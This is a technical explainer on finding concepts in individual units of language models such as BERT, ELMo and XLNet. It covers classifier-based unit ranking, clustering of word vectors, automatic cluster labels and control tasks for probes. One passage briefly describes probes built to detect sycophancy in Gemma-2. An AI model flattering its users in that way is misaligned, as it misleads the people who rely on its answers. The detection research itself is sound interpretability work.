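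Units that only identify particular words could produce most of the translation model's accuracy on English parts of speech, so a high rank for "determiner" doesn't show that a unit represents determiners as a class. Even the 1.9-point margin over the lookup may not come from context, because the translation model was trained on far more text than the classifier's 20,000 sentences, and that text probably included many words missing from the lookup. The larger margin on semantic tags is uncertain for the same reason.

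### Keeping only the top or bottom units

Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. In the masking test, they kept the trained classifier unchanged, zeroed all activations except those of the chosen units, and measured accuracy again. In the retraining test, they trained a new classifier on the chosen units alone. The table shows results for the top and bottom 10% of units unless it lists another share.

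| Model and labels | All units | Top, masking | Bottom, masking | Top, retrained | Bottom, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English part of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| The same, keeping 20% | 93.5 | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| Translation, English semantic tags | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Language model, English part of speech | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
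| Language model, German part of speech | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

In the masking test, the classifier scores 69.8% with only the top units left and 15.8% with only the bottom ones. The bottom units rank low because their weights are close to zero. With only those units left, the classifier does about as well as giving every word the most common tag. The test confirms that the ranking puts the units with useful weights first, but it can't show whether the other units contain the same information.

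The retraining test shows that the low-ranked units contain most of the information about part of speech. In the translation model, the 200 lowest-ranked units are enough to tag 80.6% of English words correctly, only 8.5 points fewer than the top 200. A low rank therefore means that this classifier relied little on a unit, not that the unit is unrelated to part of speech. Even the top 400 units do slightly worse than the word lookup.

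After retraining, the gap between top and bottom units averages 12.8 points in the translation models and 25.5 in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models distribute information more widely, but say the difference could also come from the architecture, because the language models read in only one direction. A one-directional model with the same layers would also have half as many units, so 10% of them would be a smaller set.

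### Focused and distributed concepts

LCA also measures how many units a concept takes. Dalvi and colleagues counted the top units that together hold 25% of a tag's weight mass. In the translation models, nouns, verbs and adjectives each take several dozen units. Words such as "when" and "where", the full stop and German postpositions take fewer than ten, and months take only a couple. Locations, like nouns, are spread across many units.

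Unit 1925 is one of the month units. Nine of the ten words that activate it most are months, and the other is "presidential". Unit 1960 responds to negation. Its top ten words include "no", "not", "nothing" and "neither", but also "whether" and "appeal". The top units for related tags partly overlap. Some units rank high for all forms of adjective, while others rank high only for comparatives or only for superlatives. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the model's units are organised according to a hierarchy of linguistic properties.

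The focused concepts are mostly closed classes, which have a small, fixed set of words. Two neurons may be enough to pick out the twelve month names, but no two neurons could pick out thousands of nouns. The neuron count may therefore depend more on the number of words in a class than on how the model represents the class.

Tag frequency could also matter. A rare tag adds little to the prediction loss, but the L1 penalty applies to its weights at the same rate as to a common tag's, so it will tend to end up with fewer large weights. That might explain part of the result for months, but it can't explain the result for determiners, which are very common. When Durrani and colleagues applied LCA to transformers in 2023, closed classes such as determiners and numbers took as few as ten units.

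### Removing the ranked units from the translation model

A unit can help a classifier predict nouns without contributing to translation. To test whether the units LCA ranks highly matter for translation, Dalvi and colleagues set the units of the English–French model to zero in order of their LCA rank, a few at a time, and measured translation quality in BLEU, which compares a translation's word sequences with those of a human translation.

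They compared this damage with the damage from removing units according to a second ranking, which doesn't use labels. To produce it, they trained several models on separate data and ranked each unit in one model by its highest correlation with any unit in the others. The idea is that units with a counterpart in an independently trained model are likely to matter for the task. Removing the top 50 units in this second ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5.

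Removing units in LCA order did less damage than removing them from the top of the second ranking down, but more than removing them from the bottom up. Units for semantic tags mattered slightly more than units for parts of speech. The translation model evidently uses some of the units LCA finds. It is unclear whether it uses them more than other units, because the experiment did not compare them with randomly chosen units, and the bottom of the second ranking is a weak baseline.

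The evidence is better for some individual units. In preliminary experiments, Dalvi and colleagues could control whether the translation came out in the present or past tense by changing the values of verb-tense units.

### LCA on transformers

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied LCA to four models. BERT and XLNet are transformers of the same size, ELMo is an LSTM, and T-ELMo is a transformer version of ELMo. For each model, they joined the vectors from all layers and trained a single classifier on the result. BERT has 13 layers of 768 units, counting the embedding layer, so its joined vector has 9,984 units.

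Choosing the penalties by hand had proved slow and error-prone, so they automated it. For each pair of values, they trained a classifier, ranked the units and computed

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{penalised}})$$

The first bracket is the gap in the masking test between the top and bottom 20% of units. The second is the accuracy the classifier loses to the penalties when it has all the units, where $A_{\text{free}}$ is its accuracy with no penalty and $A_{\text{penalised}}$ is its accuracy with the pair under test. A pair of penalties that lowers accuracy by one point therefore scores higher than no penalty if it widens the gap by more than one point.

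For part-of-speech tags in BERT, the chosen penalties gave 90.2% with the top 20% of units, 28.5% with a random 20% and 16.9% with the bottom 20%. This gap is weak evidence for the ranking, because the search selected penalties that make it wide. For CCG supertags, the same test gave 75.1%, 71.1% and 59.1%, so the top units were only slightly better than random ones.

Durrani and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of top units that, after retraining, comes within about half a point of the full model's accuracy:

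| Labels | Number of tags | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| Chunks | 22 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |
| All units | | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |

They conclude that syntax takes more units than word-level properties. The supertag figures are doubtful evidence for this, because the algorithm can select up to 1,272 units before it reaches any supertag's second-ranked unit. Chunks are better evidence, since they take more than twice as many units as parts of speech in BERT, despite having half as many tags.

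The penalties also differ between tasks. For BERT, the search gave a $\lambda_1$ of 0.001 for parts of speech, 0.0001 for chunks and 0.00001 for supertags. The tasks that seem to need more units therefore also have a weaker L1 penalty, which lets more units keep a sizeable weight. Retraining on the selected units makes the comparison fairer, but the units are still ranked by classifiers with different penalties.

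#### Random units do nearly as well

When a small set of units does as well as the whole model, it may seem to show where the model stores a concept. For comparison, Durrani and colleagues retrained classifiers in 2023 on equally large sets of random units and of the lowest-ranked units. The table includes the multilingual model mBERT and dependency labels, for which the classifier received the vectors of both words in the relation.

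| Model and labels | Share of units | All | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, part of speech | 5% | 96.2 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 93.2 |
| BERT, semantic tags | 5% | 92.1 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| BERT, chunks | 10% | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 91.6 |
| mBERT, English part of speech | 5% | 94.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.5 |
| mBERT, English dependencies | 15% | 91.5 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 |

In BERT, the top 5% of units beat a random 5% by about two points. In mBERT, the part-of-speech classifier does equally well with the best units or the worst. Any set of about 500 units is enough to recover the tags, so it is hard to call the top 500 "the part-of-speech units". LCA can fairly be described as finding one good set among many. Durrani and colleagues also say that many such subsets coexist, and that this makes it harder to isolate and control a concept.

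Part of this redundancy comes from joining the layers, because a residual coordinate often has similar values in neighbouring layers. In RoBERTa, Durrani and colleagues identify coordinate 750 as a unit for "-ing" verbs, such as "trying" and "considering", in both layer 1 and layer 2. These are probably two readings of one unit. A random 5% of all 9,984 numbers will include at least one reading of roughly half of the 768 coordinates.

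The redundancy can disappear with further training. After fine-tuning XLNet to judge whether a passage answers a question, the bottom units' accuracy on parts of speech fell from 91.2% to 10.4%, even with a retrained classifier, while the top units still reached 94.7%. The same fine-tuning had almost no effect in BERT. The top units in XLNet and RoBERTa also moved towards the lower layers, and Durrani and colleagues suggest that the upper layers had specialised in the new task.

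#### Which layers the top units come from

In most of the models, the top-ranked units for suffixes and parts of speech are in the lower layers, and those for supertags are in the upper layers. BERT's top-ranked units are spread more evenly across layers. XLNet uses fewer units per tag than the other models but about as many in total, so its tags share fewer units.

Durrani and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that one classifier for all layers gives a sharper answer than a separate classifier for each. In T-ELMo, earlier work with separate classifiers had found layer 1 best for parts of speech, with layers 2 and 3 almost as good. The joint classifier takes its top units mainly from layer 1. However, an L1 penalty would produce the same result if the three layers held much the same information and layer 1 had a slight advantage. In that case, separate classifiers would describe the model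 better, because they would show that all three layers contain part-of-speech information.

Researchers have since applied similar rankings to larger models and other concepts. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses an L1 penalty alone to select units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, in models that include Llama and Gemma. The selected units come from many layers but are concentrated in the last layer. This fits the finding that syntax is in the upper layers, but it could also reflect activation scale, which often grows towards the end of such models.

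### How a weight differs from an overlap score

A unit's IoU with a concept depends only on that unit, its threshold and the labels, but its classifier weight also depends on the other units, because all the weights are learned together. A unit can therefore match a concept well and still get a weight of almost zero if another unit supplies the same information.

A classifier can also give a large weight to a unit that has no information about the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned neuroimaging researchers about this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, and their simplest example also applies to units. Suppose the activation of unit 1 is a noun signal plus a signal for the word's position in the sentence, and unit 2 has only the position signal. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 leaves the noun signal, so the best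 weights are 1 and −1. Both units get the same absolute weight, although unit 2 contains no information about nouns.

The channel that doesn't distinguish the conditions can even get the larger weight. In a second example, channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 has the same average in both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and channel 2 has only 0.04, but the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 because this cancels noise. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition. The masking test wouldn't expose the problem, because removing channel 2 does make the classifier worse.

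Haufe and colleagues propose a correction that amounts to replacing each weight with the covariance between the channel and the classifier's output. In the second example, this gives channel 2 a value of zero. The drawback is that, for a least-squares classifier without penalties, the corrected values are proportional to the differences of means that Probeless uses, so the correction leads back to scoring units one at a time.

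The choice of inputs affects a classifier's weights more in some cases than in others. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes classifiers that detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, from the activations of Gemma-2. The classifiers took either the residual stream or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features. The top weights from the two kinds of input differed strongly, even after conversion to the same units. Adding or removing other layers made little difference to the five layer-20 weights that the paper compares.

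A unit's scale also affects its weight. A unit whose activations are ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to make the same contribution. If it duplicates a smaller unit, training with an L1 penalty selects it over the smaller one, because the same contribution adds less to the penalty. But it ranks too low against units that carry different information, because its weight is small. Sajjad and colleagues recommend rescaling every unit to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before training, since the variance of units differs greatly between layers. IoU doesn't have this problem when each unit has its own threshold.

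The ranking also ignores the sign of a weight. A unit that fires only on verbs helps to rule out nouns, so it can get a large negative weight for "noun" and a high rank, although its IoU with "noun" is zero. Ignoring the sign helps with units such as 1902, the verb unit that uses both signs, because LCA can rank it highly for both present and past tense. But its weight for a single "verb" tag that covers both tenses might be close to zero, like its correlation.

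A unit's classifier weight and overlap score are most useful together. If a unit has a large weight for "month" but fires on months no more often than on other words, it is probably cancelling noise. If a unit fires on nearly every month but has no weight, it probably duplicates another unit and should gain weight when the classifier is retrained without the top month unit.

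## Finding concepts by clustering BERT's word representations

Overlap scores and trained classifiers both start from labels, so neither can find a concept that no annotator thought of. In a 2022 study, Dalvi and colleagues instead grouped words by the similarity of their BERT vectors, without using labels, and then asked people what the words in each group had in common. They use the term "latent concept" for a group that people can interpret.

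Clustering avoids the closed vocabulary problem. For example, part-of-speech and semantic tags don't single out animals, but clustering BERT's vectors produces one group of land animals and another of sea animals. However, each group describes a layer's whole vector of 768 numbers, so connecting a group to a single unit takes further work.

### From five million words to 1,000 clusters

The procedure has six steps.

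1. Draw 250,000 random sentences, or about 5 million tokens, from a corpus of 2018 news.
2. Reduce these to about 210,000 tokens by leaving out closed-class words, words that occur only once, and most occurrences of frequent words.
3. Run the sentences through BERT and store the vector of each remaining word at the embedding layer and at each of the 12 layers above it. If the tokenizer has split a word, average the vectors of its subwords.
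4. Sort the vectors of each layer into 1,000 clusters.
5. Pick 279 of the final layer's clusters at random and have three annotators name them.
6. Compare the clusters of every layer with standard labels such as part-of-speech tags, using automatic taggers and word lists.

Step 4 uses agglomerative clustering, which starts with every token in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges two clusters until 1,000 are left. Ward's criterion determines which two to merge. It picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between tokens and the mean of their cluster. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with $n_A$ and $n_B$ tokens and means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the increase is

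$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

Merging two single tokens at a distance of 3 gives an increase of 4.5. Merging two clusters of 200 tokens each, with means at a distance of only 1, gives an increase of 100, so the single tokens merge first. The criterion therefore tends to produce compact clusters and few very large ones. A class as common as "noun" will be split across many clusters, however BERT represents it.

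The cuts in step 2 are meant to reduce memory use. The algorithm needs the distance between every pair of vectors, and 200,000 vectors form about 20 billion pairs. Dalvi and colleagues put the memory requirement at about 400 GB. This requirement grows with the square of the number of tokens, so all 5 million would need about 250,000 GB. Other merging criteria would have needed less memory, but they rely on their own assumptions about the data's shape and noise.

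Dalvi and colleagues chose the number of clusters by judgement because two standard methods gave unreliable results. They settled on 1,000, which avoided both clusters of more than 1,000 tokens and large numbers of clusters with fewer than five word types. The average cluster has 210 tokens.

### Concepts that the sample rules out

The clustering excludes closed-class words, so no cluster can represent determiners, prepositions or pronouns. Linguistic correlation analysis (LCA), the classifier-based ranking, finds small sets of units for these classes, among others, but clustering can't confirm or contradict its findings for these three.

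The treatment of frequent words is less clear. The 2022 paper describes discarding tokens with a frequency above 10. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) used a sample of the same size from the same news corpus but kept up to ten occurrences of each word. The first study probably did this too, because one of its annotated clusters contains the names of months, which must occur far more than ten times in 5 million tokens of news.

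Capping each word at ten occurrences keeps frequent words in the sample but can lose some of their meanings. If a word has a certain sense in 5% of its uses, ten random occurrences will miss that sense 60% of the time. The cap also flattens word frequencies, so the share of nouns in the sample differs from the share in ordinary text. An IoU computed on the sample would therefore not apply to ordinary text.

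### What the annotators found

The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, together with the sentences the words came from. They decided whether the cluster was meaningful and, if so, gave it one or more labels. They judged 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) meaningful.

The second question used the tree of mergers that the algorithm produces. For 187 clusters, the annotators also saw each cluster's sibling, the one it would merge with next, and decided whether the two would make sense together. They said yes for 142 pairs (75.9%). For instance, a cluster of American rock bands has British rock bands as its sibling.

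Agreement on the first question was 0.61 in Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Raw agreement was 92%, but because nearly 90% of the answers were "yes", chance alone would give about 78%. The kappa measures each annotator's agreement with the consolidated labels, which the annotators' own answers helped determine, so agreement between two independent annotators could well be lower.

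The 87.1% would be easier to interpret with a comparison group. People are good at finding something in common among a few dozen words, and Dalvi and colleagues don't report how often annotators would accept a random group, or one made from a simpler model's word vectors. Some clusters are too specific for this to be a serious doubt, such as the two sibling clusters for decimal numbers used for money and for percentages. *ConceptX (2022)*, an annotation platform for the same method, lets annotators look up unfamiliar words with a web search.

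The annotation produced 174 different labels according to the paper's main text, or 183 according to its appendix. Of the 174, 152 are semantic, 11 lexical (such as a shared suffix), 10 morphological and one syntactic. Annotators were instructed to prioritise semantics when naming a cluster, and the sample contains no function words. Both choices favour semantic labels, so the counts are weak evidence that BERT's final layer organises words mainly by meaning.

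Many clusters combine several properties. One could contain the first names of German footballers at the start of sentences, and its label would include the country, the sport, the type of name and the position in the sentence. Other clusters reflect associations in BERT's training data. One groups "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", and includes "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that doesn't mention anyone's sex.

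### The 90% rule

Naming all 13,000 clusters by hand would have taken too long, so Dalvi and colleagues used automatic labels for the comparison between layers. They count a cluster as matching a label if at least 90% of its tokens carry that label. For a cluster $C$ and the set $L$ of tokens with the label, the rule is

$$\frac{|C \cap L|}{|C|} \ge 0.9$$

The left side is the cluster's purity. Like a unit's precision, it ignores how many tokens with the label are outside the cluster.

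If the sample contains 80,000 nouns and a cluster consists of 210 of them, the cluster's purity is 1, but its IoU with "noun" is 210/80,000, or about 0.003. Purity is the more sensible score here, because nobody expects one of 1,000 clusters to contain all the nouns. IoU is more useful for a small concept, such as the names of the months. With the cap of ten, these would account for about 120 tokens, so a cluster could contain nearly all of them and little else.

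Because the rule leaves out coverage, the number of matching clusters doesn't show how much of a concept they account for. If 100 clusters match "noun" and have 210 tokens each, they contain 21,000 of the 80,000 nouns, or 26%. If they have 50 tokens each, they contain 6%. In both cases, the reported result would be "10% of clusters match". The other nouns could be in clusters that mix them with verbs and adjectives. Dividing the number of correctly labelled tokens in all matching clusters by the total number of nouns would measure coverage.

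Purity also tends to rise as clusters get smaller, reaching 1 when every token has its own cluster. Sajjad and colleagues report that their results are not sensitive to the number of clusters they chose, which is reassuring for moderate changes in that number. However, the formula printed in their paper divides the overlap by the number of words with the human label instead of the number in the cluster, so no small cluster could match "noun". Since they found many clusters that match part-of-speech tags, they presumably used the purity rule to compute their results.

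For each type of label, the following table gives the number of final-layer clusters that pass the 90% rule and the layers where matches are most common. A cluster can match labels of several types.

| Type of label | Matches among 1,000 final-layer clusters | Most common in |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (fine tags) | 297 | middle and upper layers |
| Capitalisation | 229 | upper layers |
| Semantic tag | 96 | middle and upper layers |
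| CCG supertag | 87 | middle and upper layers |
| Chunk | 63 | middle and upper layers |
| WordNet category | 39 | embedding and lower layers |
| First word of the sentence | 35 | last layers |
| Shared letter sequence | 20 | embedding layer |
| LIWC category | 15 | embedding and lower layers |
| Shared suffix | 5 | lower-middle layers |

Merging the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes raised the share of matching clusters to 50%. Merging tags can never lower the share, since a cluster that is 90% singular nouns is at least 90% nouns. The increase comes from about 200 clusters that mix fine tags from the same broad class, such as singular and plural nouns. The remaining half of the clusters don't match even a broad class.

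A cluster that matches no labeled concept may still be coherent. Some of the unmatched clusters combine several forms of a verb, and one consists of compound words, a category the researchers had no label for. Others made no sense to the annotators.

### How the clusters change from layer to layer

In the embedding layer, many clusters consist of words that share a sequence of letters. Dalvi and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, because two words that share a subword also share part of their averaged vector and so are close together whether or not the subword means anything. These clusters become steadily rarer in higher layers, where the vectors depend more on context. Clusters based on suffixes persist into higher layers than the others, probably because a suffix such as "-ful" has a grammatical function.

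WordNet and LIWC categories match the clusters best in the embedding and lower layers, perhaps partly because these word lists ignore context, as the embedding layer largely does. In higher layers, BERT separates occurrences of the same word by context, and the clusters better match part-of-speech and semantic tags, which can differ between occurrences.

Dalvi and colleagues scaled each curve in their comparison to its own maximum, so the curves show in which layer each type of label peaks, but not which type is most common in a given layer. RoBERTa and XLNet follow broadly similar trends, except that matches with linguistic tags drop sharply in XLNet's last layers. The researchers suggest that these layers specialise in the model's training task.

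Sajjad and colleagues extended the comparison to seven models. Averaged over layers, the share of clusters matching at least one label ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, with 47.2% for cased BERT. They speculate that a harder training task, such as handling many languages, makes a model learn more about language. But much of the difference may come from spelling, because 48% of XLM-RoBERTa's clusters match a shared letter sequence, and the multilingual tokenizers split words into many small pieces. XLNet also outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks despite having a smaller share of matching clusters.

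### BERT ConceptNet

The annotated clusters contain too few tokens to train and test classifiers on most concepts. To get more, Dalvi and colleagues labelled new text automatically and released the result as BERT ConceptNet (BCN).

The researchers first tried assigning each new token to the cluster with the nearest mean, but this worked poorly because the clusters have irregular shapes. A logistic regression that predicts a token's cluster from its BERT vector did better, with 75% precision on held-out data. They ran it on 2 million new sentences and kept only the assignments made with a confidence of at least 0.97. They then gave each remaining token the labels that annotators had given to its cluster.

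BCN has 997,195 labelled instances, an average of 5,731 per label, but they are unevenly distributed. One of several clusters of adverbs ending in "-ly" has 75,166, while a cluster of fictional characters has 114. The paper doesn't give the precision after the 0.97 threshold, but it should be above 75%. The threshold also removes borderline tokens, so a classifier trained on BCN is trained mostly on easy examples.

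### Getting back to single units

Ward clustering uses only the distances between vectors, and rotating the axes doesn't change them. If we applied a random rotation to BERT's 768 coordinates, every unit would change but the clusters would be identical. The clusters alone therefore provide no evidence that any individual unit has a meaning.

Two clusters can be far apart because their tokens differ slightly on many units, even if no single unit separates them. A distinct cluster therefore doesn't imply that some unit detects it.

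Researchers can use the clusters as new concept masks, in place of part-of-speech tags, when scoring or ranking units. Dalvi and colleagues tried this with LCA on two concepts, "person" from the standard semantic tags and a BCN category of names that annotators had labelled "Muslim name". LCA needed 74 units for "person" and only 19 for the narrower category. The researchers conclude that BCN makes it possible to find units specialised in very specific aspects of language.

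They describe the experiment as preliminary, and several differences between the two datasets could explain the result:

- The name category has 2,748 tokens but only 106 word types, so each name appears about 26 times on average. Splitting such data into training and test sets at random, as the paper seems to describe, puts most names in both. The classifier can then succeed by recognising particular names.
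- The researchers added an equal number of random tokens from outside the category. Few of these are likely to be personal names, so a classifier could do well by detecting names in general. The "person" data came from ordinary annotated text, where the tag is much less common than in a balanced sample.
- A logistic regression on BERT's vectors chose the BCN tokens, and LCA trains a logistic regression too. If both used the same layer, the category would be easy for LCA to separate by construction.

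A fairer experiment would use names from other backgrounds as the negative examples, give both concepts the same number of word types, and test on names absent from the training data. A random set of 19 units would also be a useful baseline, since random units do nearly as well as top-ranked ones for many tags.

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, compared broad and narrow concepts on a larger scale. They found 17 clusters of adverbs, including one for frequency ("rarely", "sometimes") and others for manner or degree, in the final layer of a BERT model trained for part-of-speech tagging. They then ranked units for each cluster and for all adverbs together with Probeless, which uses the difference in mean activation. The table shows how many of the top ten units the broad concept shares with each cluster, on average.

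| Broad concept | Number of clusters | Average overlap in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 17 | 3.6 |
| Nouns | 13 | 2.8 |
| Numbers | 17 | 2.3 |
| Adjectives | 17 | 2.1 |

Two sets of ten units drawn at random from 768 would share 0.13 units on average, so these overlaps are well above chance. But some overlap is inevitable because the broad concept's mean activation averages over the tokens of its clusters. Probeless also tends to rank units with large activations high, even for unrelated concepts. Comparing the top units for adverb clusters with those for numbers would show how much of the overlap is specific to adverbs.

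### Labels from a language model

Mousi and colleagues mainly aimed to replace the human annotators. They gave ChatGPT the list of words in a cluster and asked for a short label. This is much cheaper than human annotation, so they could label 600 clusters in each of 13 layers of five models, or 39,000 in all.

Three people checked ChatGPT's labels for 269 of the clusters in BCN. They found 90.7% of the labels acceptable and judged three quarters of those precise, although they agreed only moderately about precision (a kappa of 0.34). ChatGPT's labels were better than the human labels for 82 clusters, equally good for 121 and worse for 58.

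A content filter caused ten of the 58 failures, including one on a cluster about crime and assault. In eight others, the words shared a grammatical or lexical property rather than a topic. For example, ChatGPT labelled a cluster of third-person singular verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles". Some of the other errors occurred because ChatGPT saw only the words, without context. It labelled a cluster of cricket scores "Numerical Data" until the researchers supplied sentences. Adding sentences improved the label in 11 of the 40 remaining cases.

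Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors, but the evaluation would still test only whether a label fits the words in the cluster, not whether the cluster includes the other words that fit the label. ChatGPT supplied accurate labels for 21 of 26 clusters that the BCN annotators had found uninterpretable. It may have recognised connections that people missed, or it may have written descriptions broad enough to fit almost any list. Asking it to pick the cluster's tokens out of a mixed set, using only the label, would help distinguish these explanations.

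### Explaining predictions with clusters

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) uses clusters to explain individual predictions. Its method, LACOAT, first clusters the words of a model's training data. Given a new sentence, it finds the words that contributed most to the prediction and assigns each to a cluster. The other words in the cluster show which aspect of the word the model may have used, such as whether it treated "trump" as a verb or as a name. A language model then summarises the connection in a sentence or two.

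In a test with 50 predictions, annotators said the clusters helped them understand 44, while the written summaries helped with 17. Assigning new words to clusters is less reliable in the upper layers. For a BERT model trained to tag parts of speech, the first choice was correct 100% of the time in layer 2 but 84% in the final layer, where clusters lie closer together. The correct cluster was among the top five choices 99% of the time.

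Training for a task seems to rearrange the clusters. In the final layer of the part-of-speech model, 87% of clusters pass the 90% rule for a tag, compared with 30% in ordinary BERT, although the two studies used different texts and numbers of clusters. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models (2022)* directly compares a model's clusters before and after such training.

To test whether the clusters matter for predictions, Yu and colleagues subtracted a cluster's mean vector from the vector RoBERTa uses to classify a text. This changed 44% of its predictions about whether film reviews were positive, while subtracting a random vector of the same length changed 0.14%. The random vector is a weak comparison because a cluster's mean also contains whatever all the vectors have in common, and removing that alone could disrupt the model. The mean of a different cluster with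 the same predicted label would be a better control. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models (2025)* intervenes more precisely, removing only the component of the vector that points in the direction of the cluster's mean.

### Larger samples and curved regions

Researchers no longer have to discard most of the corpus because of memory limits, since K-Means clustering doesn't need the distances between all pairs of vectors. It assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, then moves each centre to the mean of its cluster. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models (2025)* uses K-Means to cluster the vectors of models trained on program code.

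In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) propose a small network that replaces each token's vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, then tries to reconstruct the original from it. Tokens with the same entry form a cluster. On vectors from the language model Qwen, Ward clustering needed 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger samples. For 500,000 tokens, K-Means used 17.5 GB and took about seven minutes, while the new method used 2.5 GB and took about nine. Removing a cluster's direction changed the confidence of Llama-2's predictions more with the new method than with K-Means or Ward clustering. With RoBERTa, K-Means did slightly better on two of three tasks.

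K-Means, like Ward's criterion, still favours compact, rounded clusters. A concept might occupy a curved region, such as a long arc, which either method would cut into pieces. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) look for such regions in GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first use UMAP, which links each token to its nearest neighbours and then places the tokens in 50 dimensions so that neighbours stay close. HDBSCAN then finds dense areas of any shape and leaves out tokens in sparse areas.

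Their method assigned a median of only 45% of tokens to a region, and the share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. Ward clustering assigns every token to a cluster, so some of the words in its clusters may not belong to any distinct group. But the 45% also depends on the settings. A region needs at least 50 of the sample's 100,000 tokens, so a concept found on fewer than one token in 2,000 can't have its own region.

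Specht and colleagues had a language model classify the regions in two of the models. In Qwen3-8B, 53% were syntactic and 40% semantic, while in Llama-3.1-8B the two types were about equally common. Syntactic regions were most common in roughly the first half to two thirds of the layers, and regions that combine syntax and meaning became more frequent after that. BCN's labels were mostly semantic, but the difference may be due to the text as much as to the models, since function words were not filtered out of this sample. For over 93% of regions in both models, the current token explained the grouping better than the next one did, and no region depended on the next token alone.

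The new method doesn't fully solve the memory problem, because HDBSCAN limits the sample to about 100,000 tokens, half as many as Dalvi and colleagues used. The clusters are no closer to single units either, because UMAP also works from distances between whole vectors. Rotating a model's axes would therefore leave each token's neighbours unchanged.

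## Testing whether a match between neuron and concept is real

A high IoU or a large classifier weight can come from something other than the concept, such as memorised words, the ranking method, the corpus or chance. Even if the match is real, the model may not use the neuron.

### Memorised words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for memorisation by training a probe on labels that have no linguistic content. They give every word type a random part-of-speech tag, which applies to all its occurrences. For the sentence "They watch the watch", the labels might be:

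| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| They | pronoun | preposition |
| watch | verb | adjective |
| the | determiner | noun |
| watch | noun | adjective |

"Watch" can be a verb or a noun, but its control tag is the same in both cases and is unrelated to the tags of other verbs or nouns. A probe can therefore learn the control task only by memorizing each word's tag, and it has no basis for predicting the tags of words that were not in its training data.

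Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM model that Durrani and colleagues later analyzed with LCA.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

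The large hidden layer raises accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points, but it lets the probe learn most of the random tags. The probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. In a similar test for dependency relations, an arbitrary rule attached each word type always to itself, always to the first word of the sentence or always to the last. The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned this rule slightly better than the real syntax (93.0% against 92.3%).

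These results support LCA's choice of a linear classifier, though a linear probe also memorises a lot. They also make layers harder to compare. Probes on ELMo's first layer are slightly more accurate on real tags than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second have higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may be more accurate because they can identify words more easily there.

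*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to control tasks. Its own probing method reached 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags. That small gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes control accuracy partly to the vectors, which usually contain the word's identity, so a probe can use them to look up a random tag. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same vectors than for comparing models.

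*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) also builds a control task from random tags. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state from a chain of reasoning steps will work when copied into another run. States from early positions work more often, so position is a likely shortcut. To test for it, one control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had learned more than position. For a unit that matches "proper noun", the shortcut to control for might be capital letters.

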